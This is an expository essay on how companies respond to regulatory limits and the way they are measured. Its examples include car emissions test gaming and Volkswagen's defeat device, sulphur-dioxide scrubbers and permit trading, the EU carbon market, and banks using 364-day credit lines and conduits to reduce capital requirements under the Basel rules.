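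Reynaert studied the European car market from 1998 to 2011 and found that official emissions ratings fell by 14%. Carmakers achieved this by fitting better technology and gaming the test, not by changing the mix of cars they sold or making them smaller.

The test procedure made it possible for carmakers to game the rating. The laboratory cycle that Europe used until 2017 had gentle acceleration and low speeds, and its rules let carmakers prepare the test car in ways such as inflating the tyres well, taping over gaps in the bodywork and leaving out optional equipment. Much of this was legal. Each of these steps lowered the rating without changing the car the customer bought.

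The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared drivers' own fuel records with the official ratings. It found that cars burned about 9% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. Over that period, the official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre to about 120, a drop of 29%. Adjusted for these gaps, the average fell from about 185 grams to about 170, a drop of 8%.

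People who log their fuel may drive differently from others, and air conditioning and faster driving widen the gap without any action by a carmaker. But both ends of the comparison use the same kind of records, so a steady difference between drivers who keep logs and everyone else would not make the gap grow more than fourfold. The period also begins before the binding limit, so the law explains only some of the growth.

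Reynaert concluded that the limit missed its target and that its costs exceeded its benefits. The weakness was in how officials measured CO2 emissions, and he did not take the result as a case against limits. A stricter test would have forced carmakers to fit costlier technology, raising prices further. In a summary for general readers, Reynaert writes that the much larger CO2 savings would still have made the policy worthwhile. He traces the rule's design to politics within the EU, where some countries make heavy cars and others light ones.

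Volkswagen went much further to pass a test for a different pollutant. Diesel engines emit less CO2 per kilometre than comparable petrol engines, which made them attractive under a CO2 limit, but they emit more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The United States limits the nitrogen oxides each car may emit. Volkswagen could not meet that limit at a cost and performance it found acceptable, so it programmed its cars to recognise the test.

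Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference when they drove the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen in September 2015. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017, and has spent more than 30 billion euros on fines, repairs and settlements.

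The software was illegal, unlike taped door gaps, but in both cases the manufacturer optimised for the official test and the car performed differently in ordinary driving. In 2017 the EU replaced its laboratory cycle with a more demanding one and began testing nitrogen oxides on the road, but it still regulated emissions through limits.

The case also shows how a failed measurement can restructure an industry. Diesel cars made up about half of new car sales in the EU in 2015 and less than a tenth a decade later. City bans, tax changes and the growth of hybrids also contributed to the fall, so the scandal was not the only cause.

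### The limits in 2026

In the US, Biden administration rules would have required carmakers' new vehicles to average about 50.4 mpg by model year 2031. The limits announced on 28 September require improvements of up to 1% a year, with a target of 34.9 mpg, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). Officials expect the change to lower the price of a new car by about $1,300.

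By then there was no fine for missing the limit, because Congress had reduced it to zero in July 2025. In February 2026 the EPA (2026) also concluded that it had no authority to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles in response to climate change, which removed a parallel set of limits. Experts quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* call the new standards "seemingly inconsequential", since carmakers face no penalty for missing them.

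NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), the final version of the previous year's proposal, changes both the fuel-economy limits and which vehicles count as trucks. The proposal would have returned many crossovers to the car category from model year 2028 and ended credit trading, which let a company that beat its limit sell the surplus to one that missed. Those sales had been a large source of income for companies that made only electric cars.

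General Motors wrote off $1.6 billion on electric vehicles in October 2025 and blamed both looser emissions rules and the end of the tax credit for buyers. Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges that December and stopped making the all-electric version of its F-150 pickup. The end of the tax credit on 30 September directly reduced demand, so these retreats do not show the effect of the fuel-economy limits alone.

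Technology already in the cars has been slower to disappear. NHTSA forecast that some companies would beat the loosened limits for model year 2027, partly because they had already fitted equipment to meet the stricter ones. By contrast, the Finnish payroll tax's effects on firm size disappeared when the notch was removed. Carmakers had also seen a loosening reversed. DieselNet's *USA* recounts that the first Trump administration cut the required yearly improvement from almost 5% to 1.5% in 2020, and that the EPA tightened the limits again in December 2021. Meanwhile, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed with California to keep to stricter limits than the federal ones. A company that needs several years to develop a car may reasonably ignore a limit that the next president could change.

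EU limits are tighter and still carry a fine. New cars must average about 94 grams of CO2 per kilometre from 2025 to 2029, under a new test that gives higher readings than the old one. For each gram over its own target, a carmaker owes 95 euros for every car it registers. An excess of 5 grams on a million cars would cost 475 million euros. In 2025 the EU let carmakers average their results over 2025, 2026 and 2027, so that a good year could make up for a bad one.

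Existing EU law requires a 55% cut from 2021 levels by 2030 and a 100% cut by 2035, which would end sales of new petrol and diesel cars. On 4 November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted by 48 to 30 to lower the 2035 target to 87.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). The committee's text is a negotiating position, and the 100% target remains law until the EU's institutions agree on a change. Leroy (2026), in *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035*, describes the text as more generous to carmakers than a compromise France and Germany reached in October.

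The committee also wants to let carmakers offset emissions of up to 7.5% of the 2021 level by using low-carbon steel made in the EU. A company could then meet part of its exhaust emissions limit by changing where it buys its steel.

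## Emissions caps and the invention of cleaner technology

Drivers have their own reasons to want a car that burns less fuel, but in 1970 few would have paid extra for cleaner exhaust, because the benefit went to everyone who breathed the air. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, concluded that the government had to shape the market. A pollution limit does this by requiring every firm it covers to buy or build something that meets the limit, so an inventor with a cheaper way of meeting it can count on customers.

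An emissions cap's effect on invention depends on whether existing technology can meet it. If it can, firms mostly buy equipment that is already on sale, and inventors compete to make it cheaper. If it can't, firms have to invent something, stop selling the product or get the limit changed. Setting a limit that existing technology can't meet is called technology forcing, and Gerard and Lave (2007) argue in *Experiments in technology forcing* that its results depend heavily on how officials carry it out.

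### Ninety per cent by 1975

In the early 1960s, California at first required carmakers to meet an exhaust limit only after the state had approved devices that could meet it. Independent companies developed some, and the state set a deadline of 1966. The carmakers then announced that they could comply by modifying their engines, and the independent companies, left without customers, quit the business, according to a chronology from MIT OpenCourseWare.

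The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) from 1975 cars to be at least 90% below 1970 levels, as EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) restates. They also required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides from 1976 cars. Lawmakers knew that the technology to meet these limits did not exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade group for makers of emission controls. They expected the deadline to lead companies to develop the technology.

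The Act allowed the head of the EPA to suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. It was hard for the EPA to judge whether they could, because the carmakers knew most about what was feasible and a 1969 legal settlement barred them from sharing emissions research with one another. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how, between 1972 and 1975, the EPA used its own technical assessments and a series of hearings to get the information it lacked.

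Five manufacturers applied for a suspension. The EPA refused in 1972, a federal court sent the case back, and in April 1973 the agency granted a one-year suspension but imposed interim limits, which were stricter in California. Congress and the EPA allowed further delays, and in 1977 Congress set the final dates. The full cut in hydrocarbons took effect in 1980, five years late, and the cut in carbon monoxide in 1981, six years late. For nitrogen oxides, Congress set a weaker limit than it had first ordered.

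The interim limits were still strict enough that almost every carmaker fitted catalytic converters to its 1975 models. A converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe containing a ceramic material coated with platinum and palladium. On the metal's surface, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. By 1981 most new cars had a "three-way" version that also broke down nitrogen oxides. This version works only if the engine keeps its air-fuel mixture within a narrow range, so carmakers added oxygen sensors and electronic engine controls.

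Eugene Houdry, a French engineer, had already patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, but oil companies put lead in petrol to stop engines knocking, and lead ruins the catalyst. A converter therefore needed unleaded petrol to last for years. In 1974 the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The limit on what carmakers could sell therefore also changed the fuel that refineries made.

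Congress limited what came out of the exhaust pipe and left the method to the companies. Honda met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter by using an engine that burned its fuel more completely, which weakened the American companies' argument that the standard was impossible to meet.

The catalytic converter is better evidence against the strong version of Meadows's claim than anything in the fuel-economy record. European companies fitted converters to the cars they exported to the United States in the 1970s, but converters became standard across the European Community only after its own limits took effect around 1993. The same manufacturers and engineers made different cars depending on whether a market had the limit.

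### Scrubbers for power stations

The United States regulated sulphur dioxide from power stations in several ways between 1970 and 1990, which makes it possible to compare what each rule led people to invent. Sulphur dioxide comes mainly from burning coal, irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes it by passing the smoke through a spray of limestone and water, which binds the sulphur. London power stations had scrubbers in 1926, but only three scrubbers were working at American plants in 1971.

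Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, counted American patents on sulphur dioxide control. Before 1970 inventors filed no more than four a year, although the government had paid for research since 1955. After Congress passed national standards in 1970, the number never fell below 76 a year. Annual changes in public research spending explained only 4% of the variation in patents, while the timing of laws explained 39%, or 64% in a more carefully selected set. Taylor and colleagues chose the years in which they expected inventors to respond to each law, which gave them some room to match the peaks, but the jump around 1970 is too large for that choice to matter. A patent study by Hounshell and co-authors found that innovation in nitrogen oxide controls at power stations in Japan, Germany and the United States also came only after strict rules.

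The first American limit for new plants, in 1971, was 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel burned. A plant could meet it by burning coal that was naturally low in sulphur, by washing sulphur out of the coal, or by installing a scrubber. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to require a percentage reduction as well, partly to protect the jobs of miners who dug high-sulphur coal. Under the 1979 rule, most new plants had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide they would otherwise have emitted, and the cleanest had to remove 70%.

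Washing removes less than 30% of the sulphur, so it could no longer satisfy the rule alone. Patents on it fell steeply, and inventors turned to dry scrubbers, which are cheaper than wet ones and remove 80 to 90%. The direction of invention changed because a second metric was added, while the 1.2-pound limit stayed the same. The episode is therefore little evidence for or against the weak version of Meadows's claim, which concerns changing the value alone.

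Wet scrubbers also improved as plants used them. Early ones clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Utilities began to hire chemists to run them. Taylor and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the electricity generated with scrubbers cut operating costs by 17%. The cost of building a standard scrubber halved over roughly twenty years.

But the rule covered only new and substantially modified plants. Utilities could avoid it by keeping old plants running, and they bought fewer scrubbers than the industry had expected.

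### A cap on total emissions

In 1990 Congress replaced the scrubber requirement with a cap. From 1995 about 260 of the dirtiest generating units needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and from 2000 the programme covered more than 2,000 units. The final cap was about 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Plants could buy and sell permits, so a plant that could cut emissions cheaply might cut more than it had to and sell its spare permits.

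The cap made better scrubbers worth more to plant owners. Suppose a plant would emit 40,000 tons a year without controls. A scrubber that removes 90% leaves 4,000 tons, and one that removes 95% leaves 2,000. The second scrubber earned its owner nothing extra under the earlier mandate, but under the cap it saves 2,000 permits a year, worth $200,000 at $100 each.

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, tested whether inventors responded to the Act. Patents on sulphur control fell after 1990, although economists usually predict that permit trading encourages more invention than mandates do. But the scrubbers that plants installed were different from earlier ones.

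| Rule in force when the plant installed its scrubber | Scrubbers | Removing less than 90% | Exactly 90% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 limit | 80 | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| 1979 percentage rule | 41 | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| 1990 Act | 26 | 4% | 12% | 85% |

Under the 1979 rule, scrubbers bunched at exactly 90% removal, much as French firms bunched at 49 employees. Nearly all the scrubbers below 90% were at cleaner plants that had to remove only 70%.

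To link this to invention, Popp built a stock of knowledge from past patents:

*K*(*t*) = sum over *s* of e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s*+1))) × *PAT*(*t* − *s*)

*PAT* is the number of patents granted in a year, and *s* is the number of years since then. The first term reduces the weight of patents as they age, and the second raises it gradually as the new technology spreads. A patent counts for 0.22 in its first year, 0.48 after four years and 0.13 after twenty. Popp then estimated how this patent stock affected the scrubbers that plants installed, allowing for coal prices and other regulations.

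The average patent granted before 1990 cut the cost of running a scrubber by about $4,000 a year, out of about $3 million, but did almost nothing to increase the share of sulphur removed. Patents from the 1990s also cut operating costs, and each year's patents together raised the share removed by about 1.6 percentage points.

Taylor and colleagues read the same history differently. The best wet scrubbers were already removing 95% of sulfur dioxide by 1989, before the cap existed, and most of the fall in the cost of building scrubbers had also come earlier. The cap then ended hopes of a large market for dry scrubbers. Even when Popp assumed that patents took 17 years to have their greatest effect, he found that the older ones made no difference to removal. But his data cover the scrubbers that American plants installed, and under the mandate hardly any plants had a reason to buy the best ones.

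Popp's evidence on the 1990s also rests on 26 scrubbers. The 1990 Act gave extra permits to plants that installed technology removing at least 90% of sulfur dioxide, a reward separate from trading. Calel (2020) extended the data in *Adopt or Innovate* and found that the efficiency of new scrubbers fell after the surge of the mid-1990s. The cap probably did more to encourage plants to buy good scrubbers than to encourage anyone to invent them.

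### Cheap coal

Forecasters expected permits to cost $250 to $350 a ton in the first phase, but the price soon approached $100 and sometimes fell below it. Much of this drop came from Congress deregulating the railways in 1980, though supporters of trading often credit the market. Freight rates fell, and low-sulphur coal from the western states became cheap enough for distant power stations to burn. Popp cites an estimate by Ellerman and colleagues that switching fuel accounted for 55% of the emissions cut in 1995 and scrubbers for 45%. He also cites Carlson and colleagues, who attributed about a fifth of the fall in the cost of cutting emissions between 1985 and 1995 to better technology.

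Some of the switching would have happened without a cap, since plants near a railway already had reason to buy cheaper coal. Trading still mattered, because the 1979 rule would have denied new plants most of the benefit of cleaner coal. Plants also had to do some experimenting to burn cleaner coal in boilers designed for other coal, and patent counts don't include that work.

Cheap permits weakened the incentive to invent. Suppose each further ton costs a plant more to remove than the last, with the *q*-th ton costing *a* × *q*. The plant cuts emissions until the next ton costs as much as a permit, at *q* = *p*/*a*, where *p* is the permit price. Its gain is the value of the permits it saved minus what it spent on the cuts, or *p*²/(2*a*). With *a* = $0.03 and a permit price of $300, the gain is $1.5 million a year. An invention that halves *a* doubles the gain, so it is worth $1.5 million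 a year. At a permit price of $100, the same invention is worth only about $167,000 a year, a ninth as much.

### The European carbon market

The EU applied a similar design to carbon dioxide in 2005. Its Emissions Trading System covered about 12,000 power stations and factories in 24 countries, responsible for some 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. Low-carbon inventions then rose from 2% to 4% of patents filed at the European Patent Office within a few years. But oil prices had also risen sharply, and high oil prices had set off a similar surge in low-carbon patents around 1980.

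Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used the size thresholds in the EU Emissions Trading System to separate its effect on innovation from other influences. The system covered a glassworks if it could melt more than 20 tonnes a day, and other industries had their own thresholds. These applied to each plant, while research is usually done for the whole company. Two companies of the same size with similar research budgets could therefore face different rules because one ran a slightly larger furnace.

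Calel and Dechezleprêtre matched 3,428 firms regulated by the EU Emissions Trading System to 4,373 unregulated firms in the same country and industry, with similar sales, age and patent history. They compared how each group's patenting changed between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009. The regulated firms filed 316 low-carbon patents in the second period, 36% more than the estimated 232 they would have filed without the system. Their other patents rose by about 2%, so the work on carbon did not displace other research.

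Applying the estimate to all 5,568 regulated firms in their data gives 183 extra patents, a 9% increase for those firms. That is less than 1% of all low-carbon patents filed at the office, and about 2% of the surge after 2005. Most of the new invention came from companies outside the system. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no clear effect on companies that had earlier filed patents jointly with regulated firms.

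The result for regulated firms held up in most checks, including dropping firms that had opted into the system and matching on a later year's sales. However, a comparison with similar American firms gave a slightly negative estimate that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. American firms faced different energy prices and policies, so the comparison is less close, but it is still a reason for caution.

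Calel's later study of about 850 British firms is consistent with the first. Regulated firms increased their low-carbon patents and research spending by roughly 20 to 30%, but their carbon emissions per pound of sales did not fall. He calls the estimates "more suggestive than definitive", since few firms file such patents.

Calel argues that earlier trading schemes led to little invention because older regulation had already produced the equipment companies needed. When the EPA let refineries trade rights to use lead in petrol, the refineries installed a known refining process whose cost barely fell. Older regulation had not done the same for carbon, so companies had fewer ready-made solutions to buy.

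More recent work is mixed. In *The Effect of the EU Emissions Trading System on Corporate Innovation*, Wang found that companies' research spending rose strongly in the second and third phases but only to a limited extent in the first, when permits were plentiful. Mirova's *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* summarises a study by Colmer, Martin, Muûls and Wagner in which regulated French manufacturers cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 14% in the first phase and 16% in the second without shrinking. This appears to conflict with Calel's findings on British firms, but the two studies measure different things, and total emissions can fall while emissions per pound of sales do not.

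Coria and Jaraitė (2026), in *Innovation under dual policies*, found no effect of the emissions cap on the green patents of Swedish firms between 2007 and 2018. They estimated 0.02 extra patents per firm per year, with a standard error of 0.03. Firms under the cap averaged about 0.15 green patents a year, so even a 25% rise would have added only about 0.04, which the study could hardly have detected. Government subsidies were associated with more green patents, but the association weakened when they compared more similar firms.

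### When a limit leads to invention

Companies invented most when they took the deadline seriously. The deadline for car emissions slipped repeatedly, but the delays came with interim limits that were also hard to meet. Gerard and Lave contrast the emissions rule with an airbag mandate that the Department of Transportation issued for the same carmakers in 1969. Catalytic converters were in almost all new American cars by 1975, whereas most buyers did not get airbags until the 1990s.

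An expected limit can prompt invention before it becomes law. Patents on sulphur control reached one of their peaks in 1988, when many in the industry expected Congress to make old power stations cut emissions with cheap scrubbers. The bill failed, and the law that passed in 1990 let those stations switch to lower-sulphur coal instead.

A firm deadline does not help if the technology is too far from ready. In 1990 California required that 2% of the cars large carmakers offered for sale there in 1998 be emission-free. Carmakers could not produce such cars at a reasonable price, and the state scaled the rule back. A National Academies document calls the rule a good example of overreach.

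Each successful limit also applied to something inspectors could measure at an exhaust pipe or chimney, and inventors worked on improving whatever was measured. The 1979 rule set the percentage of pollution that plants had to remove, which led to cheaper ways of removing 90%. The cap limited the tons emitted, a measure closer to what harms lungs and lakes, and gave plants a reason to remove more than 90%.

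Most of these limits let companies choose how to comply. That let Honda avoid the catalytic converter and power stations use western coal, so the country got cleaner air for less money. It also meant that firms invented little when an old method was cheap enough. A government that wants new technology as well as lower emissions has to set a limit that the cheap method can't meet.

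## Bank capital ratios and the move off the balance sheet

Unlike sulphur dioxide at a chimney, the risk that a bank will lose more money than it can absorb cannot be measured directly, so bank supervisors regulate capital instead. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders.

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, not a reserve of cash. Suppose a bank has lent out $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If they fail to repay $10 million, the shareholders lose everything and the bank owes its depositors $2 million more than it has. Shareholders still tend to prefer less capital, because a profit of $1 million is a 12.5% return on $8 million but a 25% return on $4 million. They also know that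 deposit insurance or a government rescue may cover the losses once capital runs out.

### The 8% formula

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from 12 countries, agreed a common minimum for international banks. Under the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), banks had until the end of 1992 to satisfy

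capital / (*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …) ≥ 8%

Here *A* is the amount of each asset and *w* is its risk weight, from 0% for the safest to 100%. The bank also counts promises it might have to honour later, multiplying each by a conversion factor, which reflects how likely the promise is to turn into a loan, and then by the customer's risk weight. At least half of the capital had to be "tier 1", which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits.

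| $100 million of | Conversion factor | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a government in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | None | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to banks in OECD countries | None | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Home mortgages | None | 50% | $4 million |
| Loans to companies | None | 100% | $8 million |
| Undrawn credit lines to companies, over one year | 50% | 100% | $4 million |
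| Undrawn credit lines to companies, up to one year | 0% | 100% | $0 |

The weights were crude. A loan to the safest multinational needed as much capital as a loan to a failing restaurant, and the Committee conceded that it had made "some broad-brush judgements". It still preferred weights to a plain limit on total assets, partly because a plain limit would discourage banks from holding safe assets and because weights made it easier to count commitments off the balance sheet.

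### One day less than a year

A credit line is a bank's promise to lend a company up to a set amount whenever the company asks. The Committee used a line's length as a rough guide to its risk and gave short lines a factor of zero because they generally carried little risk. A $100 million line therefore required $4 million more capital if it ran longer than one year.

Banks responded by writing credit lines for 364 days and renewing them every year. The customer had more or less permanent access to credit, and the bank held no capital against the promise. These lines became so common that lenders call them "364-day facilities". There is little commercial reason to prefer 364 days to 366, so the accord is almost certainly the cause. The shorter line is slightly safer for the bank, which can refuse to renew it if the customer's finances weaken, but a company in trouble can draw the whole amount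 before the line expires.

The accord had a similar cutoff at one year for loans to banks outside the OECD. A lender needed $1.6 million of capital per $100 million lent if the loan had up to a year left to run, and $8 million if it had longer. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, critics argued that this had encouraged foreign banks to make short-term loans to Asian banks, making it easier for them to withdraw their money. Fixed exchange rates and high local interest rates had also attracted this lending.

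### How loans left the balance sheet

Banks used short-term credit lines to support conduits, on a much larger scale than they used them for ordinary company credit. Conduits were separate companies that existed only to own financial assets, and *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how banks financed loans through them. The arrangement worked as follows for $100 million of company loans.

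1. The bank set up a conduit with almost no capital of its own.
2. The conduit bought the loans, which typically had three to five years to run.
3. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, IOUs that usually fell due within 30 days. Most buyers were money market funds, which invest savers' cash in safe short-term debt.
4. When the IOUs fell due, the conduit sold new ones to repay the old.
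5. The bank guaranteed that it would repay the holders in full if the conduit could not sell new ones.

The guarantee left the bank with nearly all the risk of owning the loans. The capital requirement depended on the kind of guarantee. A credit guarantee, which applied whatever happened to the loans, required the same $8 million as keeping them. A liquidity guarantee applied only while the loans were not in default. Supervisors regarded it as protection against a temporary shortage of buyers and required no capital for one lasting less than a year.

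Banks then wrote liquidity guarantees that, like credit guarantees, protected holders against credit losses. The contracts defined default by signs that were slow to appear, such as a downgrade of the loans' credit rating or a rise in late payments. The IOUs lasted only a few weeks, so holders would almost always be repaid before the loans officially defaulted.

Acharya and colleagues estimate that avoiding the capital requirement saved a bank about 0.4% of a conduit's assets a year, while running the conduit earned about 0.1%. On $100 million of assets, the bank made about $100,000 a year, but it would have lost about $300,000 if it had needed the full $8 million of capital. The estimate is rough because it rests on the fees that two banks published and on an assumed cost of shareholders' money. But conduits would have been profitable under the full requirement only if that cost were less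 than a quarter of the assumed figure.

### Who lost money in 2007 and 2008

Asset-backed commercial paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. By then it was a bigger market than US Treasury bills. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors began refusing to buy new paper from conduits. The interest rate that conduits paid on overnight borrowing jumped within a day from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. By December the market had shrunk to $833 billion.

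The banks had to honour their guarantees. By the end of 2008, conduits had defaulted on only 2.5% of the paper outstanding when the run began, and no investor with a liquidity guarantee had lost money. Acharya and colleagues estimated that the sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors about $2 billion to $5 billion. They assumed that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, since most banks did not publish the figure, so the totals are less certain than the split between banks and investors.

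Sachsen Landesbank, a state-owned bank in eastern Germany, had $1.3 billion of capital and sponsored conduits that had issued $12.5 billion of commercial paper. It needed a rescue eight days after the run began. Citigroup's conduits had issued about $93 billion, slightly more than its tier 1 capital, but the bank was large enough to survive the first stage of the run.

### Were capital rules the cause?

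The most direct test comes from Spain and Portugal, where supervisors required as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet. Banks there sponsored no conduits, though two countries are a small sample. The rule did not make these banks safe, and Spanish savings banks, which kept their property loans on their books, needed a rescue in 2012.

Acharya and colleagues also followed 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees. When that ratio was one standard deviation (2.6 percentage points) lower, conduit paper was higher by about 10% of the bank's equity, compared with an average level of 25%. The ratio was unrelated to sponsorship of conduits with credit guarantees, which saved no capital. If banks had simply liked conduits as investments, the pattern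 should have appeared for both kinds.

Besides capital rules, there are three other possible explanations for the move off the balance sheet. The first is accounting. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding debts in similar vehicles. The American accounting standards board then moved to make sponsors show conduits on their balance sheets, and growth in conduits stalled. Banks later found that they could keep a conduit off their books by selling notes that bore its expected losses, which came to only about 0.1% of its assets. Citigroup restructured its conduits this way and kept less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet.

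Accounting and capital rules changed together in the United States, so American data cannot separate their effects. In Europe, new accounting standards made banks show conduits on their balance sheets, but most supervisors did not change the capital requirement. European banks kept sponsoring conduits, so they evidently found them worthwhile even without hiding the assets from shareholders.

Low interest rates poorly explain the timing of the market's growth. The market was flat while the Federal Reserve held its rate at 1% until June 2004, and it doubled as the rate climbed to 5.25%. Growth picked up in late 2004, after American supervisors permanently allowed banks to leave conduit assets out of their capital calculations. The supervisors also began requiring banks to hold $0.8 million of capital per $100 million of liquidity guarantees, but banks no longer risked having to hold the full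 $8 million.

Demand for safe assets is a better rival explanation. Companies and funds had more cash than they could place in insured deposits or Treasury bills, and asset-backed commercial paper was a close substitute. Adi Sunderam estimated in *Money Creation and the Shadow Banking System* (2015) that this demand could explain up to about half of the market's growth in the mid-2000s. About a quarter of asset-backed commercial paper also came from conduits whose sponsors were not commercial banks, though some of those sponsors bought their guarantees from banks.

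Demand of this kind can explain the size of the market, but it gives a bank no reason to prefer liquidity guarantees to credit guarantees, which would have made the paper just as safe. The capital rules gave banks that reason. They are probably not the main reason so much money flowed into mortgages and other loans, but they explain why the banks kept the risk and held almost no capital against it.

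The episode counts against the strong version of Meadows's claim, since over a trillion dollars of lending moved off banks' balance sheets. The 8% ratio did not change between 1988 and 2007. Banks were responding to the zero conversion factor and the definition of a liquidity guarantee.

### Finer weights

Regulators first tried to make the weights more accurate. Basel II, agreed in 2004, set the weight on a company loan between 20% and 150% depending on the borrower's credit rating. It also raised the conversion factor for short credit lines from 0% to 20%, so a bank needed $1.6 million of capital for a 364-day line of $100 million to an ordinary company. A 2017 revision set a single factor of 40% for most lines regardless of length, which removes the reason to stop at 364 days.

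Basel II also let large banks calculate risk weights from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied this in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using German loan records from the years when banks were switching to the new method. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new method had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests their loan officers knew about risks the official estimates left out.

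### An unweighted limit

After the crisis the Committee added a simple limit of the kind it had passed over in 1988. Under the Basel III leverage ratio, a bank's tier 1 capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures, including most commitments off the balance sheet, whatever their risk. Banks began publishing the ratio in 2015, and the Committee made it a minimum requirement in 2018. The United States had a leverage limit before the crisis, but it covered only assets on the balance sheet, so a bank could use a conduit to avoid both that limit and the risk-based one.

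The new limit matters most to banks with safe assets. Basel III also requires tier 1 capital of 6% of risk-weighted assets, before buffers. The two minimums are equal when the average risk weight is 50%, and below that the leverage ratio is stricter. A bank with $70 billion of government bonds and $30 billion of company loans needs $1.8 billion under the risk-weighted rule and $3 billion under the leverage ratio. It could therefore swap $20 billion of bonds for company loans without needing more capital. The Committee's old worry about discouraging banks from holding safe assets was reasonable, although a bank close to both limits could not make such a swap without more capital.

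Many supervisors also checked the ratio only on the last day of the quarter. A bank with $31 billion of tier 1 capital and $1,050 billion of exposures has a ratio of 2.95%. If it cuts its exposures to $1,000 billion for one night, it reports 3.1%. The easiest business to cut is repo, in which banks and dealers borrow cash for a day or so against securities.

In *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Repo Market* (2015), Benjamin Munyan used daily records of one large part of the American repo market, mostly from before banks had to publish their leverage ratios. Dealers belonging to foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion at each quarter-end, about a tenth of that market, and returned soon afterwards. American banks had much less reason to do this because they had to report their average assets over the quarter. Foreign banks were trimming their balance sheets to improve other ratios before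 the leverage ratio gave them another reason.

In 2018 the Basel Committee called this window-dressing unacceptable, and the following year it told large banks to disclose daily averages for their repo business too. Averaging removes most of the reward for window-dressing because a bank would have to stay smaller all quarter to report a smaller figure. The quarter-end dips hurt borrowers, who had fewer lenders, but the dips reversed within days, so they count as adjustment rather than restructuring.

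### Private credit

In 2010 American supervisors also withdrew the exemption for conduit assets, and by the mid-2010s the market for asset-backed commercial paper was less than a quarter of its 2007 size. But lending to companies kept growing outside banks, through private credit funds. These funds raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy investors, lend it directly to companies and usually hold the loans until they are repaid. The International Monetary Fund put the industry at about $2.1 trillion worldwide in 2023, including money that investors had promised but funds had not yet lent.

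Bank executives often blame capital rules for pushing lending off their balance sheets, and some evidence supports them. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (2021), by Rustom Irani and colleagues, tracked who held shares in large loans to American companies. Banks short of capital kept less of each loan, and non-banks took their place, especially in loans that required more capital. A limit outside the capital rules had a similar effect. In 2013 American regulators warned banks about lending that took a company's debt above six times its yearly earnings. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2018) that the most closely supervised banks cut back on risky company loans, and non-banks took over much of the business while borrowing more from banks.

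The risk weights help explain why banks would rather lend to a fund than compete with it. A bank that lends $100 million to a mid-sized company needs $8 million of capital at the basic 8% ratio. If it lends the same amount to a fund that makes such loans, and the fund's investors absorb the first losses, the risk weight can be as low as 20%, in which case the bank needs only $1.6 million. Sergey Chernenko, Robert Ialenti and David Scharfstein make this argument in *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2025).

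However, non-banks were gaining ground in American company lending long before Basel III. Private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, grew quickly and needed lenders. Years of low interest rates led pension funds and insurers to seek higher returns. Some borrowers will pay more to deal with a single lender that decides quickly and keeps the terms private. In *A Survey of Private Debt Funds* (2024), by Joern Block and colleagues, American fund managers said they mostly financed companies and levels of debt that banks would not. If so, many of their loans did not replace bank loans, though banks may refuse such loans because of the capital they would have to hold.

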